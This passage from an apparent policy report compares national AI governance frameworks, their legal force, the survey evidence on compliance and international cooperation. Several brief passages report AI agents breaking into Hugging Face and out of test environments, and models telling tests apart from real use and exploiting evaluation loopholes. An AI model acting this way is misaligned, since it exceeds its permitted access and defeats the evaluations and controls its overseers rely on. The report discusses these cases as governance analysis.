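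The National Assembly has therefore changed the Act at least as often as TC260 has revised its framework. But the 2026 changes mostly promoted AI, for example by giving AI products preference in public purchasing and helping people who have difficulty using AI. Changes to the safety duties are harder to agree on. A 2025 bill to postpone the Act for three years failed in committee. The presidential council on AI strategy has asked the ministry to amend the Act so that it protects affected people instead of users, and to divide the duties more clearly between developers, distributors and the businesses that use AI. On 6 November 2026 the council decided that the government should amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026).

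The ministry has made its largest changes through the decree and guidelines. This was quick, but it let officials decide without a vote in the Assembly whom the law protects. It also leaves companies relying on an interpretation that a court could reject.

### The EU and Vietnam

The EU's AI Act has much larger penalties than Korea's. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum would be 300 million euros, compared with about $20,000 in Korea. The EU's threshold for extra duties is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of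 the Korean one, so it covers more models. The EU has changed the timetable for several duties on high-risk systems, so companies cannot treat a date in a statute as final.

In Asia, Vietnam has also passed a general AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026.

### Legal status, penalties and practical force

People often use "binding" to mean that a rule is law, that breaking it leads to a penalty, or that companies change what they do because of it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

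| Document | Is it law? | Penalties for companies | Practical force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Yes | None | Depends on companies' willingness to cooperate |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Small fines, mostly on hold until at least January 2027 | Some already, especially on labels |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | No | None | Possibly considerable, through standards and regulators |

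The help desk's figures are modest evidence that a law can have some effect before anyone enforces it. Companies sent 212 online enquiries about labels and notices while they had little reason to fear a fine. But the enquiries came from companies that were already trying to comply, so they are not evidence of how the law affected companies that never asked.

China's framework could affect companies more than its legal status suggests, because developers that expect a recommendation to become a mandatory standard have good reason to follow it early. NIST's framework has instead gained force through state laws like the one in Texas.

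A large foreign developer can also easily afford a $20,000 fine. It might comply with the Korean Act to protect its reputation or its relations with the government, but probably not to avoid the fine. If the ministry starts enforcing the Act in 2027, its willingness to suspend a popular product will matter more than the size of the fine.

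## Whether organisations follow voluntary frameworks

Researchers study whether organisations follow voluntary AI guidance mainly by asking them whether they use a national framework, such as NIST's or Australia's, and by checking whether AI developers have kept their own public promises. The second kind of evidence is indirect, because a company may take its own promises more or less seriously than a government's advice. Both kinds suggest that policies and committees are much more common than the tests and controls the guidance recommends.

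### Use of the NIST framework

Estimates of how many organisations use the NIST framework vary widely. The highest comes from *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), by the security research firm IANS. It surveyed 113 heads of information security, and 61 percent said their organisations were "aligning to" the framework.

Aligning with the NIST framework could mean anything from reading the document to working through all 72 items. Fewer organisations reported using particular safeguards. Only 16 percent used red teaming designed for AI, 19 percent had defences against prompt injection, and about 71 percent had not yet tested their AI systems against attacks. If the same people answered both questions, more than half of the organisations aligning with the framework had done no such testing. Some may only use AI products they buy from other companies and leave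 the testing to the supplier, but NIST expects buyers to check those products.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), gives a lower figure. In a 2025 survey of business leaders by the institute and the consultancy McKinsey, 33 percent said the NIST framework influenced their decisions about responsible AI. More respondents named the EU's data protection law (60 percent), the EU's AI Act (43 percent) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI (36 percent). The share naming the OECD principles, which most national frameworks derive from, fell from 21 percent in 2024 to 16 percent. "Influence" is an even looser test than "aligning", since a company can consider a framework and then do something else.

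Public documents give a lower estimate of framework use in general. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, used a language model to search the published reports and policies of 2,972 mostly large companies, and people checked at least a tenth of the results. Only 13 percent of the companies said they aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework. The report also gives a figure of 28.7 percent, but this is inconsistent with its statement that nearly nine in ten companies had made no such commitment. Of the 13 percent, just over half cited the EU's AI Act, which is a law rather than a voluntary framework.

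Estimates based on public statements are probably too low, because they miss companies that follow a framework without mentioning it publicly. Survey estimates are probably too high, because people tend to describe their employer favourably and those with something to report are more likely to answer.

### Australia's Responsible AI Index

Australia has more detailed figures, from the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) by the research company Fifth Quadrant. The National AI Centre, which also published the government's current guidance, sponsored the index. Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI strategy at organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. In April or May 2025, seven or eight months after the Voluntary AI Safety Standard was released, about a third said their organisations had it in place, and 17 percent said the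 same of the NIST framework.

The index measures 45 practices. An organisation gets two points for each practice it has in place and one for each it plans to introduce, and Fifth Quadrant converts the total into a score out of 100. The average score was 43. This scoring is generous, because an organisation that planned all 45 practices but had none in place would score 50, which is above the average and enough to put it in the group that Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing".

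Respondents also rated their own performance, and many of the ratings were much higher than the answers about specific practices would justify:

| Subject | Rated themselves 8 or more out of 10 | Had a related practice in place |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | 58% | 23% had oversight measures suited to autonomous systems |
| Challenges to AI decisions | 57% | 30% had a way to put things right for people harmed |
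| Risk management | 51% | 30% had assessed the impact of their systems |
| Openness about AI use | 54% | 41% had told staff, customers and others about it |

The size of the gap depends on which practice Fifth Quadrant used for the comparison. For example, 37 percent had some way for a person to intervene in AI decisions, and using that practice instead would reduce the gap from 35 percentage points to 21. Even so, the table is a good reason to distrust surveys that rely only on whether a company says it manages AI responsibly.

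Nearly 250 organisations later assessed themselves with an online version of the index. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that they averaged 44, and the company concluded that two such similar results gave a fair picture of the country. However, more of the online group scored at both extremes, with 31 percent in the lowest category and 21 percent in the highest, compared with 17 and 12 percent in the survey. The online group also chose to take part, so it may not represent other organisations. As in the survey, committees were more common than controls. In the online group, 45 percent had an AI risk or governance committee, but only 20 percent had robust ways to detect new problems in running systems.

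Organisations can also fall short when disclosure is mandatory. Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. According to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), an announcement by the Australian research centre ADM+S, many had not made their statements easy to find or informative.

### Singapore, Japan and China

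International surveys provide less evidence about the Asian frameworks. The Stanford and McKinsey survey left out China, and its published results list no Singaporean or Japanese framework among the influences. Only 4 percent of respondents chose "other", which may understate the influence of unlisted frameworks because people often forget to mention a document that is not on the list. Asia-Pacific companies outside China rated the maturity of their responsible AI practices at 2.5 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.2 in North America.

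Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers* reports that only 7 percent of the 1,279 Asian companies in the UNESCO dataset disclosed any measures to protect workers from AI risks, the lowest share of any region. The figure covers disclosure on one subject, and a company could follow most of Singapore's or Japan's advice without publishing anything about it.

### Promises to the White House

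In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and helping people identify AI-generated sound and images.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

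A "no" means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. This matters most for the protection of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but its scores for individual companies do not support that figure. Companies have good reasons to withhold security details that could help thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three tests, so companies do not need to withhold everything.

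Other scores are probably too high. The average for identifying AI-generated content was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no sound or image models passed automatically. All 16 companies also got credit for joining a forum where they could share information about risks, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

Two researchers scored every answer separately and initially agreed on 76 percent of them. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. One commitment was to "advance privacy", and almost any company can point to something it has done for privacy. National frameworks contain many similarly vague recommendations, so compliance with them would be just as hard to measure.

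### Developers' own safety frameworks

By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and more developers did so after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These are company policies, but they address how much risk a developer will accept, a question NIST leaves open.

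In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

The benchmark is demanding, because the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 on every criterion would score 51 percent, almost three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

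Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell when a pause is due. Several measured their risks against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

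These scores measure only what the companies have written down. Anthropic could ignore parts of its framework, and Cohere could take precautions it has not documented. The study is good evidence that the companies have made few commitments that outsiders can hold them to, but weak evidence of how carefully they test their models.

### The Hiroshima transparency reports

Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD publishes their answers to 39 questions, on subjects from testing to the labelling of AI content. By late November 2025 it had received 24 reports, nine from Japanese organisations and seven from American ones.

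*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of the reports, a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described policies for the whole company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated mainly on its models. Some wrote as developers and others as businesses that deploy AI. A customer comparing two companies would often be unable to tell which tested its models more thoroughly.

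The format is loose so that both a tiny start-up and a large cloud company can take part. Bogen and colleagues found that preparing a report also helped the organisations internally, for example by making departments coordinate. But they recommend stronger checks on the information, because companies describe their own conduct. It is also impossible to calculate a compliance rate from 24 volunteers.

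### The missing comparison

Even accurate figures on uptake would not show that a framework had changed what companies do. A company might say it follows the NIST framework because it already did most of what NIST recommends. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem with the White House commitments and suggest that companies report what they did differently after signing.

Fifth Quadrant found that 95 percent of organisations with AI standards or guidelines had an AI strategy, compared with 83 percent of those without, and suggests that frameworks encourage systematic planning. This may give frameworks too much credit, because only 26 organisations were in the group without standards or guidelines. Larger organisations also tend to score better on the index, and they can afford lawyers and risk managers whether or not a government publishes guidance.

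Comparisons over time are also inconclusive. The average score in Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) was 44, and it fell to 43 in 2025, so the new standard did not produce an obvious improvement. However, Fifth Quadrant added some practices to the index in 2025, and the score might have fallen further without the standard. In the Stanford survey, a quarter of respondents said responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents. Yet the share of organisations reporting any incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, even though the share without such policies fell from 24 to 11 percent.

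A government could run a better test by offering 200 small firms free help with its framework, choosing half of them at random to receive it first, and paying outside testers to examine all the firms' AI systems a year later. If the first group's systems leaked less data or made fewer unfair decisions, the help would be the most likely reason.

### Why companies might comply anyway

The best-supported reason for companies to follow advice that nobody enforces is that they expect a law. In the Stanford survey, 43 percent of respondents said the EU's AI Act influenced them in 2025, although the EU was still phasing in its duties. CPA Practice Advisor's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, an accounting trade article, reports that 49 percent of respondents to another survey thought their work on AI governance had made them better prepared for new regulations, though this may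 not have been their motive. Companies in China also have to consider that regulators may judge them against the national framework.

Australia may provide a test of this explanation. The government still planned mandatory guardrails when Fifth Quadrant ran its 2025 survey, so some organisations may have adopted the voluntary standard to prepare for them. If fewer organisations use voluntary guidance now that the government has dropped the plan, the threat of a law probably mattered. But the government has since replaced the standard with shorter guidance, which will make the comparison harder.

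A law can also enforce promises that companies wrote themselves. California requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. This gives developers a strong reason to keep specific promises. It also gives them a reason to word their promises vaguely, because a promise that a company "may consider" a pause is hard to break.

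Customers could demand good practice in their contracts. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO write that voluntary standards increasingly influence purchasing and investors' expectations. The Australian figures suggest that many buyers do not yet put much pressure on suppliers. About two-thirds of organisations used AI systems from outside suppliers, but only 21 percent had checked a supplier's claims about the performance of models they could not inspect.

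Courts could treat a framework as a guide to reasonable care, the precautions a sensible company would take. Some American states already offer a legal defence to companies that follow NIST's guidance, which gives them a clear reason to follow it. Elsewhere, the argument that ignoring a framework creates legal risk rests more on lawyers' predictions than on judgments against companies that did so. Fifth Quadrant found that 34 percent of Australian organisations had taken legal advice about possible liability for AI.

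Insurers have a similar interest, since they pay when a customer's system fails. They could charge more to a company that does not test its AI, or refuse to cover it. To set a fair price, they would need to know which precautions reduce claims, but surveys of who has adopted a framework do not measure this.

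## What the frameworks share and where they differ

The table covers the seven countries that rely mainly on guidance, followed by South Korea, as of early December 2026.

| Country | Issuer and latest version | Legal status | Loss of control | AI agents | Testing body | Planned legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | TC260, version 3.0, September 2026 | Voluntary | A separate principle, and a list of behaviour already reported | A section and an appendix | Several laboratories, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory | A comprehensive AI law, with no date |
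| United States | NIST, version 1.0, January 2023, with a generative AI profile from July 2024 | Voluntary | General advice on switching systems off and halting development | Separate standards work since February 2026 | CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI), within NIST | States pass their own laws; the White House prefers voluntary agreements |
| Singapore | IMDA, framework for agents, version 1.5, May 2026 | Voluntary | Mainly a matter of malfunctions and attacks | A whole framework | AI Safety Institute; accredited private testers | Stronger safeguards for high-risk uses under study |
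| Japan | MIC and METI, version 1.2, March 2026 | Voluntary; the separate AI Promotion Act has no penalties | Tests for self-copying, for the most advanced systems only | A definition and brief advice | AI Safety Institute | A review of the Act, with no date |
| Britain | UK government, white paper, March 2023 | Voluntary | The AI Security Institute studies it | The institute tests them | AI Security Institute | A bill promised in 2024 and not yet introduced |
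| Australia | National AI Centre, October 2025 | Voluntary | Advice on keeping human control of systems | The same general advice | AI Safety Institute | Changes to existing laws where regulators find gaps |
| India | Committee for the IT ministry, November 2025 | Voluntary | One of six risks, with human override and circuit breakers | A warning about covert coordination between systems | AI Safety Institute | An AI law, with the consultation paper overdue |
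| South Korea | National Assembly, AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Statute; fines mostly on hold | Risk management for systems above a computing threshold | General duties | AI Safety Institute | Amendments to the Act |

Britain and the United States have the oldest documents in the table. Both governments have since done most of their work on advanced AI outside these documents, Britain through its institute and the United States through voluntary tests whose details it has not published. Someone who compared only the best-known documents might wrongly conclude that neither government has considered AI agents.

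### Studies that compare countries

Prabhakar and colleagues try to avoid this mistake by comparing everything a government has officially adopted by a set date, including laws, guidance, budgets and the mandates of public bodies. Their August 2026 evaluation framework divides 25 criteria into narrower questions. Evaluators score each question from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a detailed provision that specifies who does what) and cite the supporting passage. If they cannot find or reliably translate the relevant documents, they leave the question unscored, because a provision may still exist.

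The paper does not score any country's full set of documents. Its one worked example covers only legal force, giving South Korea's Act a 5 and Singapore's general framework a 2. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully drafted law can score well even if nobody enforces it, and that guidance companies take seriously can score badly. South Korea's score illustrates this weakness, because the country has put most of its fines on hold.

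*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, counts how often official documents from 2017 to 2024 mention particular themes. The documents come from the EU, the United States, China and the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. Binding legislation accounted for 37.9 percent of mentions of regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents. Among mentions of global matters, the EU emphasised cross-border data flows (32.6 percent) and the United States emphasised international cooperation (34.7 percent).

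Each of these percentages is a share of what one government wrote on one subject, so a government that hardly mentioned the rest of the world could still devote a third of those mentions to cooperation. The American results are out of date because the documents end in 2024 and President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order in January 2025.

Other researchers have built indices that score countries on their circumstances as well as their policies. The AGILE Index, led by the Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi, covers 40 countries with 43 indicators. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, such indices can reveal differences in governments' capacity that a review of documents would miss, but they may not identify which provision creates a particular right or duty.

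Zeng also helped lead the World Internet Conference study by Qiao and colleagues, which assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for risks from the most advanced AI. The study used 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for writing and updating standards, but only about a fifth had such arrangements for restricting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment. High-income countries were better prepared overall. Because the study relied on public information, a government that tests models without publishing anything would get little credit.

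The largest study used a language model to classify more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, a database of AI laws, bills, standards and other policies maintained by the Georgetown research centre CSET. In a pilot, researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. That is a small test for a method used on this scale, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* notes that a systematic check of the method's reliability is still under way.

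The documents most often covered security flaws, poor reliability, privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered subjects included the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, concentration of power and environmental harm. "Governance failure" also scored highly, but probably in error. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to overstate coverage when a text contains language about governance, which nearly every document in the database does. Most of the documents are American and many are only proposals, so the results reflect what American legislators write about more than the priorities of governments in general.

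*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic. It scores 21 laws, frameworks and company policies from 0 to 3 on how they deal with 29 kinds of risk, and the average is 0.64. The average is low partly because of the scoring method. A document needs an enforcement mechanism to score 3, so a voluntary framework can't get more than 2 for any risk, however good its advice is. A document on one subject, such as Singapore's framework for agents, would also score 0 for most other risks.

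### Counting words in translated texts

Word counts are least reliable when the texts are translations. For example, TC260 translated *anquan* as "safety" in the title of its first framework, while Xinhua used "security". A count of "safety" in translated Chinese policy would partly measure translators' preferences.

Searching for a phrase can also find the wrong risk. In the English text of TC260's 2024 framework, "loss of control" refers to ordinary malfunctions, while the entry on AI that tries to seize control from humans uses "uncontrollable".

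The English text of version 3.0 is more than twice as long as that of version 1.0, so most words will appear more often in it whether or not TC260 considers those topics more important.

Counts are still a good way to find passages worth reading, and they can reveal changes between editions if the researcher adjusts for length. A new section on agents, for example, is a real change rather than a product of translation. But Prabhakar and colleagues warn that a keyword only locates a possible provision, and that the surrounding text determines whether it applies and to whom. They add that legal terms can work differently in two countries even when their translations look alike.

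Schwab and colleagues had nobody on their team fluent in Korean, Arabic, German or Hebrew, so for texts in those languages they used AI-assisted translation, translated the results back as a check, and asked experts to settle any differences. This was sensible, but their findings on South Korea deserve a little more caution than those on Britain, because a statute's meaning can depend on a single word.

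### Similar principles and different risks

National approaches to AI are converging at the level of principles. Safety, fairness, transparency and accountability appear in almost every document in the table, largely because many governments drew on the OECD's principles.

The lists of risks have less in common. China's 2024 framework includes foreign restrictions on the supply of chips and threats to "ideological security" among the risks to AI safety, while the United States defends its chip controls on security grounds.

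The US government has meanwhile tried to shorten its own list by telling NIST to remove subjects such as misinformation and climate change.

India puts more emphasis on who benefits from AI. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian IT minister, wrote that for India and other developing countries AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. On this view, a well-tested medical tool that works only in English would be a partial failure in rural India, whereas an American evaluator would be more likely to treat the language limit as a product quality issue.

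*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials and researchers at an April 2026 meeting thought the frameworks differed mostly in language and infrastructure, not underlying goals. That is plausible for Japan and Singapore, because companies could follow both countries' guidance without much difficulty. It is wrong for chips, where China and the United States have opposite goals.

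Participants at the meeting also discussed connecting the documents while leaving them different, a less ambitious aim than convergence. A guide could match a national framework with NIST's, the G7 code and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, so that a company that had followed one would know how much of the others it had already covered. Japan's institute has produced such a guide for the Japanese guidelines and NIST's framework. These guides save companies work where two documents have similar provisions, but China's entry on ideological security has no American equivalent.

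The frameworks agree most closely on the narrower subject of labels for AI-generated content. China, South Korea and India all have binding rules that provide for both labels people can see and marks software can read. The details differ, but the three governments have reached much the same solution despite very different political systems. They face the same problem with deepfakes, and a label is much easier to specify than "fairness".

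Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments' rules for the most capable models take similar forms but differ in force. They looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, sixteen cover at least three subjects. Eleven cover all four, but only five of those have more than one provision on each. Japan covers all four without any binding law that deals specifically with general-purpose AI. The sample excludes China and the United States, so the conclusion applies mainly to governments that have to deal with models built elsewhere.

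### The same words and different conduct

Two documents may use the same word but require a company to do different things. Suppose a chatbot gives an accurate account of a historical event that embarrasses the government. The answer would not be a safety problem under NIST's definition, which concerns danger to life, health, property and the environment. In China it could be one, because *anquan* includes control of politically sensitive content. A developer that sold the chatbot in both the United States and China would have to change the chatbot's answers as well as its paperwork.

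The US government has views on political content as well, but its "ideological neutrality" rule applies only to language models that federal agencies buy.

"Human control" also covers several different practices. A hospital might use an AI agent to order medicines:

- In Singapore, the framework would have the hospital limit what the agent can buy, and have a person approve high-stakes or irreversible orders.
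- In China, people should keep the final decision at the critical stages.
- In India, humans should have final control "as far as possible", with automatic limits where the system acts too fast for anyone to review.
- In the United States, NIST would have the hospital keep a way to switch the agent off.
- In South Korea, if the agent counted as high-impact, the supplier would have to put people in charge of overseeing it and keep records.

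All five texts support people being able to intervene, but they differ on whether someone has to act before the agent places a dangerous order or only after noticing it. An agent with a named overseer and an off switch could fit the American and South Korean texts even if no one approves its individual orders, but it would not fit Singapore's.

### Four claims about direction

#### From principles to testing

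Governments seem to be moving from general principles to testing. Singapore has published testing kits and accredited private testers, Japan's institute has released a testing tool, and Britain's institute now evaluates the main models from three leading American and British developers.

Fewer than 40 percent of the countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had stable arrangements for red teaming and safety audits. India's guidelines, published in late 2025, still consist largely of principles and proposals. The United States' testing centre has even stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform.

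Schwab and colleagues also found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing large-scale risks require anyone to share the result with a named authority. None of the duties placed on public authorities applies specifically to the period before release. Britain's institute examines models before release anyway, by agreement with the companies, so a government can do more than its written rules require.

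More testing may also teach officials less than they hope. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Having excellent testers does little to protect a country from this problem.

#### From models to agents

In 2026 Singapore published a framework for agents, Japan and China added agents to their documents, and the United States began work on standards for them. Governments also still address models. South Korea's duties for the largest systems depend on how much computation went into training, and the United States runs voluntary tests of new models before release.

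Coverage of agents is also still thin. About a third of the countries in the World Internet Conference study had stable arrangements for managing agents' permissions and tracing responsibility for their actions. Interactions between AI systems were among the least covered risks in the AGORA documents. The researchers copied the database in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a newer copy might give a different result.

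A document that never mentions agents may still apply to them. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that general duties on risk, human oversight and cybersecurity can cover an agent, and Australia's advice on keeping human control does so. Some of the new guidance also repeats old advice. Computer security specialists, for example, were recommending "least privilege" decades before anyone applied it to AI agents. Counting the documents with "agent" in the title therefore exaggerates the shift towards agents, though the shift is real.

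#### From everyday harms to catastrophic risk

China is the best example of this shift. TC260 devoted one sentence to uncontrollable AI in 2024, but by 2026 it was calling for guidelines on catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report* moved in the same direction. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but the 2026 edition omits these to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. This change is partly a division of labour, since Bengio and colleagues explain that a United Nations scientific panel is addressing the wider concerns.

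Britain has moved partly the other way. It focused on extreme risks at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and in 2026 a parliamentary committee pressed the government to act on deepfakes, profiling and unfair treatment at work. Japan's list of 21 example risks does not include AI escaping human control, and India tells regulators to focus on harm that is "real and present".

Qiao and colleagues also consider everyday harms such as crime, false information and failures in critical systems more pressing, and describe the evidence on catastrophic risk as limited. But they want developers to test for dangerous abilities and set limits before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and irreversible. This is reasonable because a government can learn from repeated cases of fraud but might not get the chance to correct its mistakes after a catastrophe.

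Governments have little reason to neglect everyday harms, given how many are reported. According to the same study, an OECD monitor of media reports recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The exact figures are doubtful. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) used data from the same monitor but put the 2024 total at more than 7,900. The two reports may have counted different things, and changes in how the monitor collects articles can alter its totals. Part of the increase may also be due to journalists paying more attention to AI.

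Overall, governments have added catastrophic risk to their concerns, and only a few have made it a priority.

#### From guidance to law

National frameworks show no clear trend toward binding AI law. South Korea passed a general AI law with penalties, Japan passed a law without penalties, and Australia abandoned its plan for mandatory guardrails. American states have passed their own laws, while China, India and Britain have discussed legislation that they have not yet passed.

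Those plans are weak evidence of a trend. In November 2024, a British minister promised a bill within a year, and China dropped a comprehensive law from its 2025 agenda. Schwab and colleagues found that outside the EU and South Korea, the only texts that would require AI providers to assess large-scale risks were bills in Brazil, Chile, Nigeria and Kenya. None had become law by the end of July 2026. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April.

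The evidence for a move towards narrow laws is stronger. China and India have made labelling compulsory, China has regulated companion AI, and Australia has tightened its rules on companion services and automated decisions. A legislature or regulator can write these rules without first defining AI risk in general, and voters can easily understand the problems they address. Nobody has yet found an equally simple rule for models that might escape from a test environment.

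### Cooperation between governments

The most practical cooperation is between the safety institutes. The US government launched their network in San Francisco in November 2024. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia were among the founding members, but China and India were not. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which leaves out "safety". Members have tested AI agents together, and in February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices for automated evaluations.

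This work is modest but useful. Institutes that test an agent in the same way can check each other's results and add tests in their own languages. It also avoids most political disputes. One participant in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe argued that technical systems can be made to work together, whereas laws can at best be compatible. The institutes can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on what to do about it, but this means a bad result commits none of their governments to anything.

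China's main project is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Qiao and colleagues, its purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI development. These purposes are much broader than those of the institutes' network, and may appeal to countries that want access to AI at least as much as protection from it. The 2025 World Internet Conference report, which presents the organization as a Chinese contribution to global governance, also argues for a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls. The organization is too new to judge by its results, and its founding agreement is not evidence that members will test models together or share information about failures.

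The two projects could work side by side, since one is mainly technical and the other mainly political. The risk is that the United States and China each join a body that the other ignores. Some scientific cooperation continues despite this divide. The countries listed as nominating experts to the panel that advises on the *International AI Safety Report* include China and India, but not the United States. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in 2026.

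There is little evidence that similar national frameworks make international agreement easier. The United States and Britain both signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and both refused to sign the one from the Paris summit in 2025. The American and Chinese frameworks differ as much as any two in the table, yet in September 2026 their governments agreed to hold talks on very advanced AI. AI agents had broken out of tests that summer, which probably gave the two governments a stronger reason to talk than any shared principle did.

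More than half of the countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had stable arrangements for taking part in international work on AI, but fewer than 30 percent had them for sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises.

Shared wording would help more in incident reporting than in statements of principle, because officials need to know which events to report. Participants in the April meeting wanted common terms that distinguish near misses from failures. India's guidelines contain two definitions of an incident, and only one covers near misses. If governments agreed to use the other definition, which comes from the OECD, American officials might never hear about a model that escaped from a test in Shanghai but did no damage.
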